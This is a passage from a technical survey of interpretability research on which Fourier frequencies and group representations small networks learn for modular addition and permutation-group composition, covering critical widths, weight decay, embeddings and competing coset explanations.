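Width predicts it much better, and the form of the relationship is fairly simple. For each p, the loss falls roughly exponentially with the number of neurons until it reaches a floor:

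L(h) = L∞ + A · e^(−ch).

At weight decay 1, this curve has an R² between 0.982 and 0.995 for the eight values of p, compared with 0.857 to 0.906 for a power law. The rate c depends strongly on weight decay. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about four extra neurons at a weight decay of 0.1 and about 190 at 4, a 47-fold change in the rate. Changing p from 47 to 113 changes the rate by only about 10%. The absolute rates are less certain than these comparisons, because curves with h raised to a power between 0.75 and 2 fit almost equally well.

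### Larger problems can need fewer neurons

Also surprisingly, the critical width, which Kam and colleagues define as the width at which test accuracy reaches 90%, fell by 22% between p = 23 and p = 113. It would have grown in proportion to K if a network needed a fixed number of neurons for each frequency. In the table below, the critical widths are measurements, and the third and fifth columns come from the occupancy model.

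| p | Possible frequencies | Average width for full coverage | Critical width | Expected coverage at the critical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 33 | 34.1 | 96% |
| 47 | 23 | 86 | 30.9 | 75% |
| 71 | 35 | 145 | 29.3 | 57% |
| 113 | 56 | 258 | 26.6 | 38% |

At p = 23, the critical width almost equals the average width for full coverage, but by p = 113, full coverage takes nearly ten times the critical width on average. A network at the critical width for p = 113 should have only about 21 of the 56 frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a number of frequencies on the order of log p is enough for a large margin, so such a network can still generalise. A researcher who studied only p = 23 could easily conclude, wrongly, that networks generalise only once they have every frequency.

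Earlier theorems give widths that grow with p. For sums of two numbers, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a bound of eight neurons per frequency, or 448 for p = 113. This width guarantees that the solution the theorem describes covers every frequency, but smaller networks can generalise without covering them all. The measurements therefore only rule out using such a bound to predict the width at which training succeeds.

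Kam and colleagues attribute the falling critical width to the amount of training data. Half of the addition table contains 264 sums for p = 23, or 24 per frequency, and 6,384 sums for p = 113, or 114 per frequency. Tian's theory implies that the number of examples needed grows only about as fast as p log p, so half of a larger table exceeds that number by a wider margin. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar trend in training time. With strong weight decay and half of the table, their networks took about 15,500 passes through the training data to generalise for p = 97, but only 10,600 for p = 211.

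Kam and colleagues tested the explanation by training on four fifths of the table instead of half. With the ReLU and weight decay 1, the ratio of the critical width for p = 47 to that for p = 113 fell from 1.53 to 0.95, so the larger problem no longer had an advantage. With the square activation, however, the ratio rose from 1.14 to 1.30. More data should have narrowed that gap too, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the trend in the square-activation networks, where Kam and colleagues first found it.

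## Why some networks use only a handful of frequencies

Even a wide network can leave out most of the frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 113 and found that it relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. If each neuron had drawn its frequency at random, as in the occupancy model, the chance that the network would miss any of the 56 would have been about 1 in 180.

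### Five frequencies out of 56

The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. An embedding, a trainable table with one row per number, turned each of the two numbers into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads combined the two lists and passed the result to 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the addition table with a weight decay of 1.

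The five key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depended on them using ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

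They also ablated the neurons' activity. The weights from the neurons to the scores use about ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The embedding also contained a sixth frequency of noticeable size, but later parts of the network barely used it. Without the ablations, an analyst who looked only at the embedding would have counted six frequencies instead of five.

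Four more runs with different starting weights used three or four key frequencies each. The 20 key frequencies across all five runs included 17 different ones, close to the average of 17.4 that random choices would give. The number of frequencies per run was fairly stable, but which ones appeared looks arbitrary.

### Why a few are enough

A frequency k adds cos(2πks/p) to the score of an answer that is off by s. Kam and colleagues give a formula for the sum when a network uses the K lowest frequencies at equal strength. For s other than zero, it is

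D_K(s) = −1/2 + sin((2K + 1)πs/p) / (2 sin(πs/p)),

and for the correct answer it is K. The network picks the correct answer as long as K is larger than every other value of D_K. For p = 47, the nearest rival is the neighbouring answer, s = 1, until all 23 frequencies are present and the wrong answers tie. The gap K − D_K(1) grows as follows:

| Lowest frequencies used | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | all 23 |
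|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the nearest rival | 0.009 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 23.5 |

When K is well below its maximum, the gap grows roughly as K³. Frequency k contributes 1 − cos(2πk/p), which is about 2π²k²/p², and adding these terms gives approximately 2π²K³/(3p²).

Any positive gap is enough to bring the loss close to zero if the weights can grow freely. Giving every wave a height β multiplies the gap by β, and the loss then falls roughly as e^(−β · gap). Kam and colleagues chose the best β for each K at p = 47 and got a loss below 10⁻¹² with four or more frequencies. By the formula, this requires a β of about 108 with four frequencies, compared with 1.3 with all 23. A single frequency would need about 3,200, so four is not a strict minimum. Trained networks with a comparable number of frequencies had losses near 3, so Kam and colleagues investigated whether the size of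 the weights was the limit.

The lowest frequencies are also a poor choice because their waves are all nearly flat around the peak, so they all score the neighbouring answer almost as high as the correct one. The transformer's frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, but frequency 35 gives it −0.990. The next table adds the five key frequencies one at a time, with equal heights.

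| Frequencies (p = 113) | Score of the correct answer | Highest wrong score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 4 | 2.900 | 1.10 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.590 | 2.41 |

The five lowest frequencies would have a gap of only 0.085, about 28 times smaller.

### Growth with the logarithm of p

Random frequencies are usually spread out enough, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves how many suffice. Suppose a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, all at the same strength. If

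m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

then with probability at least ρ the gap is larger than δm for every wrong answer. Setting ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1 gives four frequencies for p = 113, six for p = 1,009 and ten for p = 100,003, although there are 50,001 to choose from in the last case.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but a network could learn more. The paper therefore also counts the frequencies in trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons). Logarithmic curves fit these counts very well across moduli spanning several orders of magnitude.

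The runs by Nanda and colleagues show similarly slow growth. Five transformers for p = 53 used 3.2 key frequencies on average, and five for p = 109 used 4.2, while the number of possible frequencies rose from 26 to 54. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the networks for p = 53 only generalised with a weight decay of 5 instead of 1.

### Weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. Those that generalised with weight decay used between two and five frequencies. Those that generalised with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used five to nine. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout makes networks need more redundancy.

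Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that weight decay favours a single frequency. When they trained a network with a learned embedding for p = 97, both the embedding and the output weights formed circles. To explain this, they compare two arrangements of the 97 output vectors. A circle uses two dimensions, while a regular simplex, in which all pairs of vectors are equally far apart, uses 96. Kam and colleagues show that using every frequency at equal strength produces such a simplex.

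The simplex separates the answers better, but its advantage in loss approaches a constant, ln I₀(1/τ), as p grows. Here I₀ is a Bessel function and the temperature τ sets the scale of the scores. For τ = 1, the constant is 0.236.

The circle has a much smaller weight penalty than the simplex. Tan and colleagues use the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, because ordinary weight decay amounts to this penalty when the matrix is a product of two trained matrices. The norm is √(2p) for the circle and √(p(p − 1)) for the simplex, or 13.9 and 96.5 for p = 97. The circle therefore has the lower total loss, including the penalty, when the weight decay coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.0029. This threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/p.

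However, Tan and colleagues compare only the two extremes. Their accounting extends to m equally strong frequencies, for which the norm is √(2mp) and the extra loss is about m · ln I₀(1/m) at τ = 1. At the threshold, where the two extremes tie, five frequencies cost half as much as either:

| Frequencies used (p = 97) | 1 | 5 | all 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss compared with the simplex | 0.236 | 0.050 | 0 |
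| Nuclear norm | 13.9 | 31.1 | 96.5 |
| Total cost at a weight decay of 0.00286 | 0.276 | 0.139 | 0.276 |

In this comparison, moderate weight decay favours a handful of frequencies over one. The exact figures are not very informative, though, because at this temperature the correct answer gets less than 3% of the probability in all three arrangements. A network that has solved the task produces far larger scores, and with a single frequency it would need very large weights to separate neighbouring answers.

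A different penalty reverses the result. Kam and colleagues fix the sum of the squared wave heights and prove that using all frequencies equally then gives the largest gap. Whether weight decay favours few frequencies or many therefore depends on how much weight a network needs to produce a wave of a given height.

Weight decay alone also can't explain why the experiments differ. Kam and colleagues used the same optimizer, AdamW, with the same weight decay of 1, and their two-layer networks for p = 113 reached an effective number of 41.8 frequencies with only 128 neurons. They suggest that the square activation makes it easy to use many frequencies. The activation can't be the whole explanation, though, because two-layer ReLU networks can also cover every frequency.

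### A shared embedding

The most informative comparison is in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, which trained networks with and without an embedding for moduli from 59 to 66. Without an embedding, networks with one hidden layer learned every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding shared by both numbers or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. The paper leaves the cause as an open question.

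Weight decay may explain why some networks use only a handful of frequencies. In a ReLU network, the height β of a wave is roughly the product of the sizes of the weights at that frequency in each matrix it passes through. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of these sizes. For a given product, this sum is smallest when the sizes are equal, and it is then proportional to β^(2/L), where L is the number of matrices. With more matrices, making an existing wave taller adds less to the penalty compared with adding a new wave.

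For p = 113, the five key frequencies need waves about 23 times taller than all 56 would need for the same gap. The relative cost depends on the number of matrices:

| Trainable matrices in a row | Cost of a wave of height β | Cost of five frequencies relative to all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (input and output weights) | β | 2.1 |
| 3 (with an embedding) | β^(2/3) | 0.73 |
| 4 | β^(1/2) | 0.43 |

By this estimate, weight decay favours full coverage in the plain two-layer network and a handful of frequencies once the network has an embedding or another layer. This matches the direction of the observed change, but it is still a conjecture, because the estimate ignores the neurons needed to cancel errors within each frequency, and training may not reach the solution with the lower penalty.

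### The input's spectrum

In the networks so far, the input code treats all frequencies alike. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies input codes that treat them differently. It represents the number a by shifting a chosen list x of p values a places around a circle. The network receives the shifted lists for a and b and has to produce the list shifted by a + b.

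With the square activation and very small starting weights, such a network learns frequencies in order of their magnitude in x. The neurons first align with the strongest frequency, and a group of as few as six grows until it accounts for that part of the target. The remaining error no longer contains that frequency, so the other neurons align with the next strongest. According to the theory, the minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its magnitude, so halving the magnitude makes this minimum eight times longer.

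In the example with p = 20, the list x is the sum of three cosines, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in that order. The theory gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, which falls to 1.56, 0.31 and then zero as each frequency is learned. The other seven of the ten possible frequencies are absent from both the input and the target, so learning them would not reduce the loss. Here one can predict how many features the network will learn, and which ones, by applying a Fourier transform to x before training.

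The usual one-hot code, which has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, contains every frequency at the same magnitude, so the theory predicts no preferred order. But a trainable embedding can lose this balance during training. If neurons learn a slightly stronger frequency sooner and then strengthen it further in the embedding, a few frequencies could come to dominate. Kunin and colleagues did not study trainable embeddings, so this too is speculation.

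### The amount of data

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* describes how the training data affects the features available to a neuron. While neurons still learn independently, each moves towards a local maximum of an energy function, which measures how closely its activation is related to the correct answers. With the full table, an odd modulus and the square activation, every local maximum is a single frequency and all are equally high. With too few examples, these maxima become unstable, and neurons learn features that help only to memorise those examples.

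Data therefore affects whether a network can learn frequencies at all, but it is less clear that scarce data reduces how many it learns. According to the same theory, once the network has learned some features, the training signal shifts towards the missing ones, which should increase coverage.

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the table used for training, with p = 113:

| Share of the table | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
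|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 3 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first column covers five runs and each of the other columns covers only one, so small differences mean little. But the network trained on 90% of the table still used only four frequencies, so a lack of data does not explain why these transformers used so few. With 10% or 20% of the table, the transformers did not generalise within 40,000 passes through the data.

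### The learning rule

The rule that updates the weights can also change the population. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons for p = 31. They compared learning rules, each combining a way of computing each neuron's training signal with an optimizer that turns the signals into weight changes. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same Fourier-based method, but the number of neurons implementing it varied widely.

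With the common optimizer Adam, the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer, calculated from the sizes of their outgoing weights, was about 154 out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused because their training signal was too weak to offset weight decay. Sager and colleagues then rescaled every neuron's signal to the same strength without changing its direction. The effective number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, the computation stayed concentrated in a subset of the neurons.

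This result is more about how many neurons share each frequency than about how many frequencies the network uses. There are 15 frequencies for p = 31, and if the 172 neurons still in use had random frequencies, the chance that any frequency would be missing is about 1 in 10,000. Losing neurons at random therefore wouldn't reduce a wide network to a handful of frequencies. For a frequency to drop out, all its neurons would have to disappear or switch to another frequency.

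### Early choice or late removal

Some networks learn every frequency and others only a handful, mostly because their setups differ. Two-layer networks with one-hot inputs learn every frequency if they are wide enough, while networks with a shared embedding or more layers usually do not. Tiwari and colleagues found that strong weight decay can also reduce the number of frequencies that two-layer ReLU networks learn.

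It is harder to attribute the disagreement between one frequency and several to differences in setup. Tan and colleagues report output weights that effectively use two dimensions, and their theory of the circle starts from this result. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the output weights used about ten dimensions, and removing any of the five key frequencies hurt performance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found single-frequency solutions only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings it searched. Several frequencies therefore seem to be the normal outcome, and it remains unclear which conditions produce just one.

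It is also unclear when the missing frequencies disappear. In the theory of He and colleagues, the starting weights largely determine each neuron's frequency in the first steps of training. The transformer's weights concentrated on a few frequencies slowly at first, then sharply between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes through the data, when weight decay was removing what the network had memorised. Sager and colleagues saw a similar delay in the number of neurons in use. Nearly all the neurons contributed equally when the network first fitted its training examples, and the contributions became concentrated in fewer neurons later, before test accuracy reached 95%.

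These observations are consistent with two explanations. Neurons may first settle on many frequencies, most of which weight decay later eliminates, or only a few frequencies may ever grow, with the rest of the spectrum left over from memorisation. We could distinguish the two by counting the neurons at each frequency throughout training, in otherwise identical networks with and without an embedding.

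## Non-commutative groups: which representations are learned, and how often

For addition modulo a prime, all frequencies are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to dominate a neuron. Most groups lack this symmetry. Their irreps differ in size, so predicting each irrep's share of neurons requires knowing whether large or small irreps get more. Two sets of experiments have so far given conflicting results on this.

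### The irreps of S₄

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The elements of the group S₄ are the 24 ways to reorder four objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. The order matters. Swapping the first two objects of ABCD and then the middle two gives BCAD, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABD.

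A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices reproduces the group operation, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible if no choice of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. S₄ has five irreps:

| Irrep | Dimension d | What the matrices describe | Distinct matrices | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | the number 1 for every reordering | 1 | 1 |
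| sign | 1 | +1 for an even number of swaps, −1 for an odd number | 2 | 1 |
| two-dimensional | 2 | symmetries of an equilateral triangle | 6 | 4 |
| standard | 3 | symmetries of a tetrahedron with the objects at its corners | 24 | 9 |
| standard × sign | 3 | rotations of a cube with the objects as its long diagonals | 24 | 9 |

The squared dimensions add up to 24, the number of elements, as they do for every finite group. A list of 24 weights, one per element, therefore splits into five coefficient matrices without losing information, just as a list of p weights splits into cosines. In commutative groups every irrep has dimension 1 over the complex numbers, and each frequency in modular addition is a conjugate pair of these irreps.

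Chughtai and colleagues describe how a network could use one irrep ρ to combine two elements a and b. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate answer c by the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For the standard irrep of S₄, the trace is the number of objects that c puts in the correct place, minus one. The correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1, so this irrep could solve the task alone. The sign irrep is not enough by itself, because it gives the correct answer the same score as 11 wrong ones.

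### One irrep per neuron

The June 2026 paper by He and colleagues studies a two-layer network with the square activation, trained on a group's whole composition table. Each neuron has separate input vectors for the two elements because their order matters. According to Theorem 4.3, a randomly initialised neuron's coefficients shrink to zero, with probability 1, for every irrep except one non-trivial one. If that irrep differs from its complex conjugate, the neuron keeps both, as a neuron keeps both k and p−k in modular addition.

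The theorem also describes what remains of the irrep. Each surviving coefficient matrix has rank one, which means that it is a column of numbers times a row. A general 3 × 3 matrix has nine free numbers, but a rank-one matrix has only five. For an irrep with real matrices, three fixed vectors u, v and w then determine all the neuron's weights, up to positive constants:

first input weight for g: uᵀρ(g)v

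second input weight for h: vᵀρ(h)w

output weight for j: uᵀρ(j)w

In the standard irrep of S₄, the first formula applies the symmetry g of the tetrahedron to an arrow v and measures how far the result points along u. The two input vectors share v, which has the same role as matching phases in modular addition.

One such neuron computes only a piece of the matrix product. Squaring the sum of its input weights gives the two squares and twice the product uᵀρ(g)v · vᵀρ(h)w. Summing this product over three perpendicular unit vectors v gives uᵀρ(gh)w, by the definition of matrix multiplication. To obtain the full trace, the network also has to vary u and w over three directions each, for 27 combinations in total. A second copy of each neuron with w reversed cancels the unwanted squares. This construction takes 2d³ neurons, or 54 for a three-dimensional irrep and two for the one-dimensional sign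 irrep. Trained neurons can be less regular, but they still have to compute the trace jointly.

To prove the theorem, He and colleagues show that early training increases an energy, which measures how well a neuron's output coefficients match the product of its input coefficients. Training could also stop at other points, such as a mixture of irreps. It reaches some of these only if the starting weights satisfy exact equalities, and the others are saddles, where the energy still increases in some direction. Training from random weights therefore has probability zero of ending at any of these points. Like the theory of equal shares, the proof relies on the small-output approximation.

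The experiments by He and colleagues used the Frobenius group of 21 elements, whose irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. The non-trivial irreps form two conjugate pairs, so there are only two possible features. The paper shows the top 20 neurons, each concentrated on a single pair. This confirms what type of feature the network learns, but not in what proportions. The coefficient matrices approached rank one during training, and accuracy reached 100%. The perfect accuracy is an experimental result, because He and colleagues have proved it only for commutative groups.

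### Why larger irreps might get more neurons

When He and colleagues trained a wide network on S₄, the share of neurons using an irrep rose with the irrep's dimension, even though the energy seems to favour small irreps. For a fixed total weight, a neuron that uses only one real irrep of dimension d can reach an energy proportional to 1/√d. If every neuron reached the highest energy available in S₄, all of them would use the sign irrep, and the network could not distinguish the 12 even permutations from one another.

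They attribute this to the random start. A random weight vector has no preferred direction, so each of its 24 coefficients has on average 1/24 of the squared length, or norm. An irrep of dimension d has d² coefficients and starts with d²/24 of the total:

| Irrep of S₄ | Highest energy, relative to sign | Share of the starting norm |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 1/24 (4%) |
| two-dimensional | 0.71 | 4/24 (17%) |
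| standard | 0.58 | 9/24 (38%) |
| standard × sign | 0.58 | 9/24 (38%) |

The trivial irrep has the remaining 1/24. Training then amplifies early leads, so irreps that start with more weight win more neurons.

This explains the direction of the trend, but no one has yet proved how the starting norm determines the final shares. He et al. list the distribution for groups with higher-dimensional irreps as an open problem. There is also reason to doubt that the final shares equal the starting ones. A neuron keeps only a rank-one part of each matrix, and the equation for its growth contains no factor for dimension. The entries of a d × d matrix start out at 1/√d times the typical size of a one-dimensional coefficient. By a standard result on random matrices, the strongest rank-one part then approaches only about twice the typical size of that coefficient, however large d becomes. The head start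 in growth is therefore much smaller than d² suggests, although even a small head start can determine which representation many neurons learn.

The equations do support a weaker prediction. They have the same form for all real irreps of the same dimension, so the two three-dimensional irreps of S₄ should get equal shares on average.

A distribution proportional to d² would also maximize the margin if each non-trivial irrep added its trace to the scores with some strength. By the averaging argument used for equal frequencies, the best ratio of the irreps' contributions to the correct answer's score would then be 1 : 4 : 9 : 9. As in modular addition, this shows that the arrangement is efficient but doesn't show that training has to find it.

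### Input codes that favour some irreps

The input code can also influence which irreps a network learns. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine a sequence of k elements. They encoded each element by rearranging the entries of a chosen list x, as Kunin and colleagues did for addition. With very small starting weights, two-layer networks again learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on the Fourier transform of x.

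Marchetti and colleagues define the power of a d-dimensional irrep in x as d times the sum of the squared entries of its coefficient matrix. The one-hot code has equal power at every frequency in modular addition, but its power differs between the irreps of S₄. There, every coefficient matrix is an identity matrix, so the power is d², which is 1, 4 or 9 for irreps of dimension 1, 2 or 3. Larger irreps thus have more power in the usual input code as well as in the random weights.

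The number of neurons needed depends on the sequence length k. A two-layer network needs a width on the order of 2ᵏ to learn the task perfectly, because it has to combine all k elements at once. A recurrent network can combine them one after another in k steps, and a deeper network can combine them in neighbouring pairs, which takes about log k layers.

### Networks in which small irreps win

Chughtai and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the S₄ result in networks trained on S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. The non-trivial irreps of S₅ have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The networks had trainable embeddings and 128 ReLU neurons, and trained on 40% of the table with a weight decay of 1. In the network the team examined most closely, 119 neurons carried the four-dimensional standard irrep, seven carried the one-dimensional sign irrep and two were always off.

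The standard irrep contributed most to the network's performance. Removing its contribution from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the sign irrep's contribution raised it only to 0.0009.

They then trained 50 networks with different random seeds and counted an irrep as learned if the correlation between its trace and the network's scores was above 0.005. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, at about equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional one.

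These results rule out a model in which each neuron independently learns a random non-trivial irrep with probability proportional to d². Under that model, the six-dimensional irrep would get 36/119 of the neurons on average, and the chance of all 128 neurons missing it would be about 10⁻²⁰. The sign irrep would get about one neuron on average and be missing from a third of the networks.

The paper also lists the irreps that these networks and one-layer transformers learned with four seeds per group. In the table, "std" is the standard irrep, "std × sign" is its product with the sign irrep, and 5a and 5b are other five-dimensional irreps.

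| Group and seed | Network without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| S₅, 1 | sign, std × sign, std, 5a | sign, std × sign |
| S₅, 2 | sign, std | sign, std × sign |
| S₅, 3 | sign, std, 5b | sign, std |
| S₅, 4 | sign, std | sign, std |
| S₆, 1 | 5b, std × sign, 5a, std | 5b |
| S₆, 2 | sign, std, 5b | sign, 5b |
| S₆, 3 | sign, std × sign, 5a, 5b, std | sign, 5b |
| S₆, 4 | sign, 5b, std × sign, std | sign, 5b |

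S₆, the group of reorderings of six objects, has ten non-trivial irreps: the sign, four of dimension 5, and five of dimensions 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16. The last five account for 86% of the starting norm, but none of the eight networks learned any of them. In A₅, the group of even reorderings of five objects, the five-dimensional irrep has the largest starting norm. Only two of the four networks without attention learned it, while all four learned the four-dimensional irrep.

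Transformers learned fewer irreps than the other networks, despite having more parameters. The difference is largest for addition modulo 113, where the transformers learned three or four frequencies and the others learned ten to fifteen.

Chughtai and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In their analysis, every network used the same algorithm based on irreps, but which irreps it learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. They had expected the S₅ networks to use irreps of dimension 4 or less, since four dimensions are enough to distinguish all 120 reorderings, but five-dimensional irreps were fairly common.

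The standard irrep also appeared more often than its product with the sign, although the product performs better for the same total weight. The simplified equations of He and colleagues give the two irreps equal chances, but they apply to the square activation, and the chances may differ with ReLU.

These experiments also show how much a list of possible features helps. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely contained two of the six non-trivial irreps, and the 50 networks together contained five, so we know of the sixth only from representation theory.

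The two teams used different activations, architectures, training data and regularisation, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. One possible cause is pressure to use few embedding dimensions, which Chughtai and colleagues suggest may limit the number of irreps learned. In their S₅ network, the standard irrep took up 16 dimensions of each embedding and the sign irrep took up one. The six-dimensional irrep would need 36. For an irrep of dimension d, the starting norm and the number of embedding dimensions it occupies both grow as d², so this pressure would work most against the irreps with the largest starting norms. Neither paper tests this explanation by changing one condition at a time.

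Width doesn't seem to explain the difference. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the successful networks learned. Some of the smaller networks learned the sign early, then replaced it with a larger irrep late in training. In those networks, at least, the final mix of irreps was not determined solely by what individual neurons learned early on.

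### Cosets instead of irreps

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the S₅ and S₆ experiments with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), but explained the results differently. They argue that the networks use subgroups and their cosets, and that irreps show up in the analysis only as a by-product.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 reorderings of five objects that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets divide all 120 reorderings into five classes of 24, according to where each reordering moves object 5.

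A neuron can use these classes by assigning values to the five places, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Suppose the first reordering moves object 5 to place i, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The neuron subtracts the value of i from the value of j. The result is zero exactly when i = j, meaning that the combined reordering moves object 5 to place 1. A positive activation therefore rules out every answer that moves object 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of object and place, and together they are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

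Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups for one whose cosets explained the neuron's input weights, which they measured by dividing the summed variance within the cosets by the total variance. This ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and below one in a million for the vast majority of these. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

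Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value after training. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, which happens in about half of the cases where i and j differ, while the absolute value is nonzero in all of them. The change reduced the average loss on S₅ from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that the irrep algorithm does not predict this improvement. However, He and colleagues' account of modular addition also relies on the part of the ReLU that behaves like an absolute value, so the result is weaker evidence against irreps in general than against the specific algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

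The two accounts overlap. If every matrix in a subgroup leaves the vector w unchanged, the input weight vᵀρ(h)w is the same for all elements h of a coset of that subgroup. The neuron in the example has this form. Its v is the list of five values, which add up to zero as the standard irrep requires, while w corresponds to object 5 and u to place 1. It therefore fits the rank-one pattern of Theorem 4.3, but the theorem allows any vectors and does not explain why training would produce vectors tied to subgroups.

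The two accounts differ in which neurons count as copies of the same feature. A neuron that tests whether object 5 moves to place 1 and one that tests whether it moves to place 2 are both copies of the standard irrep if irreps are the features, but they are two different features if cosets are. Stander and colleagues found an average correlation of 81.4% between the output weights of neurons for the same coset. The average was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups differed only in which object they fixed, or were related in a similar way. This suggests that the networks use these neurons differently even when they share an irrep.

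Conversely, one type of circuit, based on the symmetries of a pentagon, used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in others. Counting irreps would give two features here, while counting cosets would give a single type of circuit. S₅ has seven irreps but 156 subgroups, so even when the task is fully known, coverage depends on which mathematical objects an analyst lists. Another way to compare the two accounts is to check formally how well each explains a network's accuracy.

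### The distribution as an open problem

In MAIS-05, an open problem from September 2026, Levine asks how the probability that the network learns each possible set of irreps depends on width and weight decay. The network has one hidden layer. Its weights start as independent normal draws and follow gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

Levine cites the tables of Chughtai and colleagues as the data such a theorem would have to explain. Their networks do not match the problem exactly, because they had trainable embeddings and were trained with a different optimiser on only part of the group's multiplication table. A solution would also describe only which irreps are learned, not how many neurons carry each one.

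Existing results cover only parts of the problem. The theorem on equal shares applies to commutative groups with unlimited width and no weight decay. The role of width is less clear, since the critical width that Kam and colleagues measured for modular addition falls as the group grows. For S₄, a solution would have to reproduce the advantage that large irreps have when there is no weight decay. It would then have to show whether stronger weight decay reverses that advantage, or whether the preference for small irreps in S₅ and S₆ instead comes from the embeddings, the ReLU or the missing part of the table.

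## How many neurons carry the same feature

A list of the frequencies or irreps in a network doesn't show how many neurons carry each one. In modular addition, a frequency needs several neurons because their phases have to cancel. For other tasks, one theory predicts many interchangeable copies of each feature, another predicts a single neuron per feature, and a third predicts features spread across a whole layer.

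### The 1/N law

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, calculate how much a network gains from averaging. Suppose that n copies of a small subnetwork all approximate the same function f. Copy i outputs f(x) + eᵢ(x), and the last layer adds up the copies with weights aᵢ. If the errors are uncorrelated with one another and with f, the mean squared error of the sum is

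(Σ aᵢ − 1)² · F + Σ aᵢ² · Eᵢ,

where F is the mean square of f and Eᵢ is the mean square of copy i's error. The first term vanishes when the weights add up to 1. The second is then smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/Eᵢ, which gives a total error of

1 / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + … + 1/Eₙ).

If n equally good copies of a feature each have error E, their combined error is E/n. If the number of copies grows in proportion to the width N, the loss falls as 1/N.

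The weights matter when the copies differ in quality. If two copies have errors of 1 and 4, their plain average has an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the better copy alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the error to 0.8.

The law also depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the plain average of n equally good copies has an error of E · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρE. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies reduce the error to 19% of E, and a thousand copies only to 10%.

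### Copies in a network that squares numbers

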